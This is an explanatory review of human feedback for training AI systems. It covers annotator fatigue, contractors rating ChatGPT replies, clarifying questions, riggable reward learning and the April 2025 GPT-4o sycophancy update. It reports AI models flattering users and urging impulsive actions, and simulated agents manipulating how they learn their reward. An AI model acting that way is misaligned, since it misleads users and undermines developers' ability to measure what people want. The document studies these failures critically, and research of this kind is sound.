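Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels, two people choosing at random would agree a fifth of the time, so the share of matching pairs of labels fell from about 94% to 68%. Kappa for the whole dataset was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" on a common scale. A developer who saw only that figure would not have known that the later labels were much less consistent.

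Runs of identical labels also became longer. The average run was 1.4 to 1.5 labels in the practice round and 1.7 to 1.9 in the last two batches. The rise was clear for two of the three students. These two also produced more runs of five or more from the fifth batch on, when agreement was falling most. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot.

But even the later runs were short. In the finished dataset, about 15% of tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If a careful annotator saw these tweets in random order, two neighbouring tweets would have the same label with probability 0.15² + 0.42² + 0.43², or 0.38, and the average run would be 1/(1 − 0.38), or about 1.6 tweets. An annotator whose labels shifted to 10% positive, 35% negative and 55% neutral would average about 1.8, even if they read every tweet. Habit could therefore explain the longer runs, but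 so could a change in the tweets or in the annotators' standards.

Speed was a poor sign of carelessness. The students' median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in the practice round to under 9 by the sixth batch, but they sped up most early on, while agreement was still high. They spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about. Some of the speedup may have come from practice.

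The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time have similar energy and similar standards for borderline cases, and recommend that annotators finish each batch within a short period.

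I doubt the timing alone explains this gap. In the first two batches, the students labelled tweets less than a day apart on average, but they had also just finished training. At 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, they could only have labelled 901 tweets within a minute of one another by working through them almost simultaneously. They could not see one another's labels in the software, but if they were sitting together, they may have discussed the hard cases.

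The sharpest drop in agreement came in a batch that overlapped with end-of-term university tests and deadlines, and the last batch took a month in the run-up to exams. Repetition, lack of time and falling interest may all have contributed, and the study can't separate their effects. With only three annotators, one person's bad month could also have a large effect on agreement, because each annotator belongs to two of the three pairs being compared.

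### A long telephone survey and a short one

A randomised experiment can better isolate the effect of the number of questions. In *AI Telephone Surveying*, Leybzon, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) had an AI interviewer call 104 American adults from a survey panel. They randomly assigned each call either a survey of 123 questions, which took about half an hour, or a version with 46 of the same questions. Seventy people picked up, 41 answered at least one question and 30 finished.

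Of the people who started either version, 73% finished, but only 57% of those who started the long version did. Leybzon and colleagues do not give a figure for the short version, but if the 41 people were split about evenly between the two, roughly 90% of those who started the short version finished it.

People who finished the call rated the two versions about equally at the end. Several days later, human interviewers called participants, including some who had hung up partway through, and those who had received the short version were much more positive. One likely reason is that only people who stayed on the line gave the first rating. But the follow-up reached only 24 people, so the difference could also be due to chance.

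The recordings contained a couple of cases of straightlining, where people gave the same response to a series of questions without listening to them in full. Survey firms often train human interviewers to notice this and stop the survey, but this AI interviewer could not detect it. Leybzon and colleagues suggest that people may feel less accountable to a machine, though they did not test this. They also cite an older study in which 24% of people broke off automated phone surveys, compared with 2% with a human interviewer.

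However, being asked a second time does not always put people off. An earlier version of the AI interviewer had called the same 104 people about six weeks before, and only 32% of those who started that survey finished it. Before the second survey, the developers reduced the interviewer's stuttering and long silences, and stopped it from guessing what people meant by vague answers. The two surveys also had different questions and ran on different days of the week, so these fixes may not explain all of the rise in completion. Still, a better interviewer may offset some of the burden of being asked again.

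### People paid to rate ChatGPT

Annotators for large AI companies may do this kind of work for months. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for the technology news site 404 Media, describes how OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate possible replies. The report draws on internal documents and on real prompts that Cox saw.

*Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, an article on the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, summarises the routine. A contractor states in one sentence what the user wanted and compares four replies. The contractor then notes at least three ways the replies match or depart from the behaviour OpenAI wants, and scores each reply from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve).

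One contractor in North America earned more than $50 an hour and called the work fairly repetitive, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. The contractor said the guidelines changed often and were sometimes hard to reconcile. In Krosnick's terms, the repetition would reduce motivation and the changing guidelines would make the task harder. Higher pay could compensate for some of this, but the guidelines would still be inconsistent.

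Requiring written reasons should discourage people from rating replies they haven't read, but a contractor can have a chatbot write the reasons. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that multiple contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* adds that some projects may have more than 10,000 contractors, and that one worker said colleagues used AI "all the time". A former contractor said they had "felt no joy in the work" and turned to AI for "a little boost". In such cases, the rating OpenAI gets may look thoughtful, but it reflects another model's impression instead of a person's.

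IBTimes Australia also quotes a contractor who has trained models for several companies. This person either pays "zero attention" and chooses at random, or picks the worst output on purpose. Picking the worst does more damage because those errors all go in the same direction. An allowance for random answers, like the one Christiano and colleagues made, doesn't cover these deliberate errors.

These accounts come from a handful of anonymous workers, and unhappy workers may be more willing to talk to a journalist. They show that some people behave this way, but not how many. We also cannot tell how much of the behaviour repetition causes, because some contractors may have cut corners from their first day to save effort.

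### Users who say nothing

Users have even less reason to answer, since nobody pays them. WildFeedback, a dataset built from conversations with ChatGPT, contains feedback from 38,992 of 1.02 million conversations, or about 4% (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, *Feedback by Design*, 2026). Much of the feedback was vague, such as "wrong" or "The flow is not natural".

This figure counts comments that people made during ordinary conversations, not replies to a request for feedback, so it is not a response rate. Many conversations probably gave users nothing to correct. WildFeedback also identified the comments automatically, so the count depends on what its method classified as feedback.

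The few who respond may differ from everyone else. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 conversations and 200 of them go badly. If 8% of the 200 dissatisfied users and 2% of the 800 satisfied users respond, the developer receives 16 complaints and 16 favourable comments. Half of the responses are complaints, although only a fifth of the conversations were bad. A developer who knew both response rates could recover the original totals by dividing each count by its rate, but developers usually see only the responses.

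Counting silent users as satisfied would also be a mistake. In this example, 184 of the 968 users who say nothing had a bad conversation. That is 19%, almost the same as the 20% among all users.

Suppose complaints fall from 16 to 8 the following month. The chatbot may have improved, so that only 100 conversations went badly. The 900 satisfied users would then send 18 favourable comments, and complaints would make up 31% of responses. Or the chatbot may be no better, but dissatisfied users have grown tired of complaining and now respond only 4% of the time. The developer would then receive 16 favourable comments, and complaints would make up 33% of responses. With so few responses, the developer could not tell which had happened, and might wrongly conclude that the chatbot had improved when users had only tired of complaining.

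### Why users hold back

Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 chatbot users to find out why people give so little feedback. Eleven had experience with complex tasks such as coding and research, while the other five mostly used chatbots for simpler ones, such as factual questions or advice on clothes. They analysed the interviews using the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation, which require people to be relevant, truthful and clear, and to say neither too much nor too little. They identified four barriers to feedback, each involving both the chatbot and the user.

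| Barrier | What the chatbot does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Drifts away from the goal | Restarts the chat or finishes the work alone |
| Verifiability | Makes claims that may be false and take effort to check | Accepts the output without checking it |
| Communication | Replies politely but unhelpfully, without asking what the user meant | Gives vague feedback, such as "make it better" |
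| Informativeness | Leaves things out or makes changes nobody requested | Gives too little detail, such as "try again" |

The most common complaint, from 10 of the 16 participants, was that the chatbot lost track of the conversation. Many users responded by repeating the request, and one put this down to "sheer laziness". But users may not think the effort is worthwhile if corrections don't work. One participant stopped giving feedback if the chatbot got basic things wrong more than twice. Another said they probably wouldn't try a task again if it had taken seven prompts in the past. These users had learned that further answers were unlikely to help, and Krosnick's theory would predict the resulting loss of motivation.

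Other people had never given feedback, so fatigue does not explain their silence. Several of the less experienced users did not know they could correct the chatbot, and one pointed out that ChatGPT had never asked them to. Asking more often could reduce this kind of silence, even if it discourages people who already know how to complain.

Some people also know what is wrong but can't explain it. One said they knew what they wanted but lacked "the right adjectives", and another found it hard to describe where parts of a chart should go. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each barrier is, particularly since the experienced users all came from large technology companies and universities, but they suggest that a chatbot should not interpret a short answer as a lack of interest.

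### An interface that makes feedback easier

Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface based on GPT-4o with seven tools for overcoming the barriers:

- Users can highlight part of an answer and comment on it, much as they would in a shared document.
- They can undo and redo steps without restarting the conversation.
- They can open a separate panel, where the model asks questions to turn a vague reaction into a specific instruction.
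- Buttons insert common requests, such as changing only the highlighted text.
- The system can suggest improvements to a message before the user sends it.
- The model can explain how it interpreted the feedback.
- Users can compare two versions of an answer side by side.

Twenty people did one writing task with FeedbackGPT and a different one with ordinary ChatGPT, in random order. They chose from a fellowship application, a plan for improving their neighbourhood, and a pitch for a leadership programme. The tasks drew on personal experience, so the model needed information only the participant had. Participants had to spend at least 20 minutes on each task. The researchers then coded every message that evaluated, corrected or guided the model's earlier output.

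| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback that said specifically what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Feedback that was clearly expressed | 78% | 85% |
| Average length of a feedback message | 242 characters | 585 characters |
| Participants' rating of the output, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Participants' rating of their productivity, out of 5 | 3.63 | 3.65 |

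The improvements in specificity, length and reference to the goal were statistically significant, but the difference in clarity was not. People still wrote messages such as "Need one more version". Participants tended to agree that giving feedback was easier with FeedbackGPT, and some liked being able to point to the exact words they wanted to change.

Sharma and colleagues' results support their claim that FeedbackGPT led to better feedback, at least in specificity, but not their claim that it led to more frequent feedback. They measured how much people wrote per message, not how often they gave feedback. Some of the messages' extra length may be text that people highlighted rather than wrote, because FeedbackGPT added the highlighted passage to the message along with the comment.

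The test also barely covered three of the four barriers. Under both systems, about half of the model's turns contained claims that were hard to verify. But drifting from the goal, communicating unclearly and giving the wrong amount of information each occurred in only about 1% to 6% of turns. The losses of context that most bothered people in the interviews hardly came up, perhaps because the sessions were short.

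Participants did more work with FeedbackGPT but rated the results about the same. Nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them, and one described a heavier mental load along with a greater sense of control. They may have accepted the extra effort for a single session with a new tool, especially since they had agreed to spend the full 20 minutes. In everyday use, people who see no improvement in the output could easily stop commenting. A longer trial in which people were free to ignore the tools would show whether they kept using them after the first few weeks.

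## How asking changes the people asked and the system that learns

Even a careful, sincere answer can have side effects. After telling an assistant what they want, a user may check its next draft less closely, or may hold an opinion they formed only because the assistant asked. A system trained on people's approval may learn to please them in ways that harm them.

### People check less after answering

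Deciding whether a clarifying question is worth asking usually means assuming that asking it won't change how carefully the user reads the result. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption online with 180 people in *Is That Clear?*. Each participant worked through three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or choosing an apartment in Chicago. Half answered two questions from the assistant before each recommendation, and the other half got the recommendation straight away.

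Every decision had three parts, and each part paired a fixed requirement with a free choice. For example, the smart lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose between fitting it themselves and having someone do it. The assistant asked about two of the three free choices and none of the requirements. For each participant, one recommendation met every requirement and two broke one each, for example by suggesting a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could find the flaw by comparing the recommendation with the list of requirements.

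The researchers had prepared all the text in advance with language models. During the session, a program picked paragraphs that matched the participant's answers, so the recommendations had the same structure and roughly the same length in both groups.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Recommendations accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
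| Correct recommendations accepted | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted | 39% | 52% |
| Flawed recommendations where the participant named the flaw | 38% | 30% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for naming flaws. The groups also did not differ significantly in how often they opened the sources, how much they trusted the assistant, or how often they later reported noticing a flaw (50% without questions, 40% with them). But people who had answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check.

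Acceptance rose by about the same amount for correct and flawed recommendations (15 and 13 points), so people did not become noticeably worse at telling them apart. Some of the increase was reasonable. Without questions, the program made each free choice at random, and participants in that group more often asked for a change because of their own tastes (19% of recommendations, against 11%). Someone could reject a flawed recommendation because they would rather hire an installer, without noticing the flaw, so the 13-point rise may partly reflect a better match with people's wishes.

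The stronger evidence comes from comparing flaws within the group that answered questions. When the flaw was in a part they had been asked about, these participants accepted 60% of the recommendations and named the flaw in 23% of cases. When the flaw was elsewhere, they accepted 43% and named it in 37% of cases. The group with no questions named the flaw at almost the same rate, 38%, so people seem to have paid less attention only to the topics the assistant had raised.

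Zheng and colleagues suggest two reasons. Answering a question may make a topic feel settled, or a paragraph may look right because it visibly follows the user's choice. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the paragraphs on topics the assistant had asked about also matched people's choices, while the other paragraphs followed a randomly chosen option. Another trial could match the recommendation to each person's tastes without asking, perhaps by using a stored profile.

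The shorter reading time also has a less worrying explanation. People who had answered questions already knew some of the options, and the 55 seconds don't include the time they spent answering. They also read correct recommendations faster, in 53 seconds compared with 76.

How much the extra acceptance matters depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Two-thirds of the recommendations in the experiment had a flaw. If only 10 in 100 did, then at the measured rates, asking would raise the number of correct recommendations people accept from 55 to 68 and the number of flawed ones from 4 to 5. That is worthwhile for a dinner booking but perhaps not for a dose of medicine. The participants did not face the consequences of their decisions, and they might have checked more carefully with their own money at stake.

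However, the experiment used flaws that are relatively easy to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement, but only one identified a factual error. Zheng and colleagues propose that assistants run extra checks on the parts they have asked about and prompt users to compare the result with their requirements, but the researchers have not tested either idea.

### A question can create the preference it records

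Stuart Armstrong, who studies how AI systems could learn human values, points out that when a system asks someone about their preferences, it learns about the person. At the same time, the person learns about themselves and forms preferences they did not have before.

When an assistant drafting an email asks, "Should I mention that this is her second delay?", it records the same "yes" whether the user always wanted it mentioned, realised on reading the question that the delays bother them, or had no view and decided on the spot that repeated delays deserve a mention. In the last case, the user will now expect the mention in every such email.

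Armstrong thinks that forming new preferences is essential to the process, because people's existing preferences are incomplete and contradict each other. But this also gives a system a way to manipulate people, and he sees no clear line between manipulating someone and helping them work out what they want.

A system does not need any intention to manipulate for this to go wrong. Suppose an assistant writes a weekly report and asks whether to keep it short. Short reports are easier to write well, so satisfying a "yes" earns a reward of 1 and satisfying a "no" earns 0.5. With a neutral wording, 60% of users say yes. With a leading one, such as "Most busy people prefer a short report. Should I keep yours short?", 90% do. The average rewards are:

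Neutral: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80

Leading: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

If developers train the assistant by trial and error to satisfy whatever users say they want, it will come to favour the leading question. Suppose the neutral answers were the true ones, and a short report is worth nothing to someone who wants a long one. The leading question then gives 30 users in 100 a report they have no use for. The average value to users falls from 0.80 to 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.65, even though the assistant's measured reward rises from 0.80 to 0.95.

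### Riggable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give this problem a precise definition. They consider a system that learns what to aim for while already acting on what it has learned. Its learning process takes the full history of what it did and observed, and assigns a probability to each reward function it might have to maximise. The process is unriggable if this average is the same for every policy, meaning every rule for choosing actions:

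Σ P(history | policy) × (average reward function learned from that history)

Otherwise the process is riggable. The condition has to hold at every point in the process. In the report example, the average is 60% "short" and 40% "long" with the neutral question, but 90% and 10% with the leading one. The assistant can change what it expects to learn by choosing the wording, so its learning is riggable.

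Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the first answer as their goal. Succeeding as a banker earns a reward of 10, and succeeding as a doctor earns 1. If the child already knows that their mother will say "banker" and their father "doctor", they can choose the career by choosing whom to ask. The child would ask the mother even if doing so carried a penalty of 1, because 9 is still more than 1. But the penalty would lower the child's reward in either career.

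Now suppose the parents always agree, but the child doesn't know which career they favour. Asking either parent only reveals a fact that was already true. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable, because what the child learns depends on facts outside the child's control. Armstrong's online post *Reward function learning* similarly contrasts a robot that has levers to set its own reward and a robot whose owner already has a view on whether it should cook or wash.

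Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but a system can sometimes manipulate an unriggable one. For example, a coin toss might decide whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program normally earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it earns the point if the other side wins. The chance that the program will be rewarded for a white win is 50% whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the program earns its point by losing, which is much easier to do on purpose than winning.

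The researchers also trained simulated agents on a grid of twelve squares. An agent could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and could visit either parent first. It lost 0.1 with each step. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct.

| What the agent knew | What it learned to do | Reward by its own count | True reward | Reward of an agent aiming at the mother's answer |
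|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother would say "banker", the father "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both would say "doctor" | Visit nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Nothing about either answer | Visit the father, who was closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

Even when the agent knew what the mother would say, it walked over to ask her, because only an actual answer could change its goal. When both parents would have said "doctor", it avoided them, because without an answer its goal stayed half banker and half doctor, so the money counted for 5. An assistant could make the same mistake by not asking whether the user wants a harder version of a task when it predicts they would say yes.

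These agents knew the rules of a tiny world and only had to learn the best route through it. The results show which incentives a particular way of learning creates, but not whether any current assistant has learned to choose its questions this way.

### Treating the answer as evidence

One way to remove the incentive is to treat an answer as evidence about a preference the person already had. In the weekly report example, suppose that everyone who wants a short report says yes to both wordings. Those who want a long one all say no to the neutral question, but three-quarters of them say yes to the leading one. If the assistant accounts for this, a "yes" to the leading question raises the probability that the user wants a short report only from 60% to 0.60/0.90, or 67%. A "no" lowers it to zero. Since 90% of users say yes, the average probability after asking is 0.9 × 67%, which is still 60%.

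The leading question therefore can't change the assistant's belief on average. The assistant also now expects a lower reward from asking it (0.65) than from asking the neutral question (0.80), because it knows that a third of the yes answers are misleading.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah makes a general version of this argument in the discussion of another of Armstrong's posts, *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*. If a system maximises one fixed but unknown reward function and updates its beliefs correctly, its best policy cannot involve rigging. Shah thinks the problem arises when developers train the part that acts, while a separate, fixed rule turns people's answers into preferences. The acting part can then learn things the rule ignores, such as how leading wording affects people's answers.

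In the post, Armstrong warns that the system needs correct assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to what they want. Suppose the assistant assumes that the leading wording sways only 10% of the people who want long reports. After a "yes", it calculates a 94% chance (0.60/0.64) that the user wants a short report, when the correct figure is 67%. Armstrong gives the example of a system that assumes people know what is good for them. If it gives someone heroin and they ask for more, it concludes that they like heroin.

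Shah accepts that such a system could learn the wrong thing, but replies that it would not be trying to. That distinction does not help the person on heroin, but it does affect the remedy. A developer can correct a wrong estimate of how wording sways people by assigning wordings at random and comparing the answers. But if the system gains from leading questions, it may replace any wording the developer removes with another leading one.

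Armstrong and colleagues instead propose that the system aim for what the person would have said under some default policy. They compare three instructions. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope over the next hour can write the reward itself. It can't do this if it is told to maximise the reward that was already written there an hour ago. It also can't cheat if the target is the reward people would have written had they never switched it on, because a note it writes itself is no evidence of what they would have written. In the report example, the assistant would aim for the answer the user would have given to the neutral question, whichever question it actually asked.

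This worked on the grid, where the default was to visit the mother. In real use, someone has to decide which wording is neutral, and the system has to estimate answers to questions it may never ask. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Developers would have to settle a great deal in advance, yet the reason for asking people repeatedly is that nobody could specify good behaviour beforehand.

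### When there is no fixed preference

If people had no preference before they were asked, there may be no fact for their answer to reveal. Suppose 100 users have never thought about the length of their weekly report. The neutral question would lead 60 of them to want a short one, the leading question would lead 90 to want one, and in both cases all of them would be sincerely pleased with what they get. Then 0.95 is the real value to users, and the leading question served them better, judged by their later preferences. They might still object if they learned that the assistant chose the wording because short reports were easier to write.

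Shah's argument does not cover this case because he assumes that the person's preferences stay the same throughout. He grants that they may change in the real world, and that the policy would then no longer be best.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines which preferences a system should serve when people's preferences change over time. The paper argues that common methods treat preferences as fixed, and therefore most closely resemble objectives that reward a system for influencing people or locking in their preferences.

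A small example shows both problems. A user wants long reports, and the assistant can satisfy that preference to a value of 0.5. A few persuasive questions would make the user want short reports instead, which the assistant can satisfy to a value of 1. If the developer judges the assistant by the user's final preferences, the assistant gains 0.5 by persuading the user. If the developer judges it by the user's original preferences, it gains nothing by persuasion, but it should keep writing long reports even after the user has sincerely changed their mind. It would also have no reason to let the user discover that short reports suit them better.

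Asking more questions won't settle which standard is right, because each answer reflects the person's current views, which earlier questions may have shaped. This hardly matters for the length of a report, but it matters more when people ask an assistant about their politics or their marriage.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons keep the system from asking leading questions, because the developer sets the wording. But the system still controls the reply the user judges, and can earn approval by telling people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Sycophancy includes flattery, and agreeing with someone when the facts or their interests call for disagreement.

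The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

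OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and also changed memory and how recent the data were. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought user feedback probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable replies.

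Changes that look harmless one at a time can together make a system favour flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' approval gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If approval counts for a quarter of the total, the honest reply wins by 0.725 to 0.65. If a second signal with the same scores as approval counts for another quarter, the main signal drops to half the total and the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65. Testing each addition separately would miss the problem, because the honest reply still wins when only one is added.

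In OpenAI's account, the thumbs data is one of several suspected causes. OpenAI does not describe a test in which it removed only that signal, so how much the signal contributed remains uncertain.

The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, choices and usage with those for the old one. These users seemed to like it, but their approval was poorly suited to revealing a fault that users like, and OpenAI's release process had no separate test for sycophancy. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and their impressions proved a better guide than the larger number of favourable ratings. OpenAI still released the model because of the users' positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

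OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try models early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That change should help with flattery that people come to regret, but it would do less for someone who stays happy with an assistant that never contradicts them, because long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval.

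### How far approval explains sycophancy

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that even a slight bias among the people giving feedback can have a large effect, because the reward model learns the bias from their comparisons and training then amplifies it.

Suppose annotators compare a reply that corrects the user with one that agrees, and 55% choose the one that agrees. On the Bradley–Terry scale, agreeing leads by ln(55/45), or 0.20. In the standard form of RLHF, ideal training multiplies the model's original odds of agreeing by exp(lead/β), where β sets how strongly the developer holds the model to its original behaviour. With β at 0.1, a model that used to agree half the time now has odds of 7.4 to 1, so it agrees 88% of the time. If 55% of annotators had preferred the correction, the model would correct users 88% of the time. Recent research suggests that people's preference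 between the two varies.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) measured how much people favored agreeable replies in three public collections of human comparisons. They had a language model grade how far each reply validated or challenged the user's claims. They then took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

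| Collection | Who compared the replies | Lead for agreeable replies, all claims | Lead when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as the user | 10.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public comparison site | 8.6 points | 23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 1.5 points | −2.3 points |

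In all three collections, the most common result was a tie, and much of the lead came from cases where the reply correctly agreed with the user. This counts against the simple explanation that people generally reward flattery. The 23.4-point figure, however, fits OpenAI's remark about user feedback, since it comes from people judging replies to their own messages. The collections also differ in topic and in which models wrote the replies, so who was judging may not be the only reason for the contrast. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on people's choices in these collections, so they did not measure how much the leaning would affect a model's behaviour.

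Using an AI system as the judge does not necessarily remove the leaning. The same researchers had a language model write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Its criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". A small model trained on criteria for twenty such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite of each value and 37.9% when they were neutral. The effect is modest, given that the researchers picked the twenty values because they seemed likely to produce it.

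Sycophancy can also arise before anyone compares replies. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning, which comes before preference training, teaches a model to imitate example replies. On a test of advice-giving, the three models' sycophancy scores rose from 41–53% before fine-tuning to 75–84% after it. Preference training then raised the score in only four of nine comparisons across three tests, by an average of 4.2 points.

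Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. The evidence is good for these models, but it doesn't completely rule out human approval as the source. Larger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example replies, so people's approval may have shaped those examples. The results also don't contradict OpenAI's account, which concerns the difference between two versions of GPT-4o, both of which had preference training. A late change in the reward signals could have made GPT-4o more sycophantic even if most of its sycophancy came from something else.

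### Agreement from a stored profile

Saving people's answers as a profile and including it with each request can make a model more agreeable without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to get a model to agree with a particular invented person. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. Agreement rose for every model, from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

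A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the effect probably came from what the profile said about the person, not from the extra text. The effect was smaller when a long conversation came between the profile and the message. The models were also more likely to agree inappropriately with people who signalled that they did not want to hear disagreement. Without a profile or an earlier conversation, they did so in 34% of cases, compared with 14% for people who seemed open to disagreement.

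Because both the people and the messages were artificial, these figures measure how sensitive the models are but give little indication of how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. The finding is still relevant to OpenAI's response in 2025, which included offering more personalisation to give users more control over ChatGPT's behaviour. A system that knows more about a user may also agree with them more readily. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest summarising profiles differently, or leaving them out when a task calls for correcting the user. For example, an email assistant that has noted a user's preference for a warm tone could use that note when writing to the user's colleague, but ignore it when the user asks whether their complaint is fair.

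## Detecting shallow feedback and getting better answers

A thumbs up looks the same whether the user read the email, pressed the button out of habit or enjoyed the flattery. Developers can add checks that tell some of these cases apart. Each check catches only certain faults, and most take up attention people could have given to new questions.

### Repeated questions

The simplest check is to ask the same person the same question again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about people, had ten participants return after three days to compare the same pairs of replies without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. Participants did not reliably repeat choices of "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on choices of "much better".

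A small number of repeats gives only a rough estimate. The usual 95% margin of error for an agreement rate p measured on n items is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 50 repeated items and 80% agreement, the formula gives a margin of about 11 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. With 200 items, the margin is about 5.5 points, so halving it takes four times as many repeats. For the 75 comparisons above, the margin is about 11 points, but the real uncertainty is probably larger because the comparisons came from only ten people.

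Detecting a change takes even more repeats. If agreement falls from 80% one month to 70% the next, with 50 repeats in each month, the margin of error on the difference is about 17 points, so the fall could easily be chance. With 200 repeats in each month, the margin is about 8 points, and the fall is probably real.

If people give the same answer 80% of the time when asked twice, that doesn't mean 20% of their answers are wrong. Suppose everyone prefers one of two drafts but clicks the wrong one 11% of the time. Their two answers then match with probability 0.89² + 0.11², or about 80%. Or suppose 60% of answers are firm and the rest are coin tosses, half of which match by luck. Agreement is again 80%, but 40% of the answers contain no information. We can't distinguish these cases from two rounds of answers. People may also remember their earlier answers, which raises agreement, or sincerely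 change their minds, which lowers it.

### Why repetition is not enough

Someone who always clicks the first option will give the same answer whenever a pair is repeated in the same order. Reversing the order exposes them, because they switch from draft A to draft B. The table shows how four imaginary annotators would do on three checks, assuming that in pairs with a known answer, the better draft comes first half the time and is longer half the time.

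| Annotator | Same answer when the pair is repeated | Same answer when the order is reversed | Correct on pairs with a known answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads both drafts and has a firm preference | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always clicks the first draft | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer draft | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The developer can catch annotators who choose replies by length or flattery only by including comparisons where the better reply is already known. To catch those who always prefer the more flattering reply, the developer would need pairs in which that reply is plainly wrong.

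Group totals can hide these habits. In the data behind *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), the order of the replies was random and people chose the second one almost exactly half the time. But the total would be the same if half of them always clicked the first reply and half always clicked the second. When the order isn't random, a lopsided total is ambiguous too. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a collection of human comparisons, favoured the second reply by about 5 points. The reply they read last may have swayed them, or stronger models may have written more of the second replies.

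Developers have to show each person the same pairs in both orders. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes a design with 15 pairs and the same 15 reversed, which measures how often the order swayed each annotator. With only 15 pairs, a score of 20% has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the test can identify someone who always clicks the first option but not someone who slightly favours it.

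It also matters which position people choose when they contradict themselves. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports the same test on language models standing in for annotators. The smallest model picked the same position both times in 56% of cases, which could be mostly guessing, since random choice would give 50%. The largest did so in only 18% of cases, but 94% of those favoured the first position, so it clearly had a bias towards that position.

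Rewording a question can expose a habit of saying yes. Someone who answers yes to both "Is this draft too blunt?" and "Is this draft too soft?" is probably just agreeing, while a no to both makes sense if the draft is about right. Answers to subtler rewordings are harder to interpret. If a user finds a draft "direct" but not "blunt", the two words may mean different things to them.

### Planted errors, speed and runs

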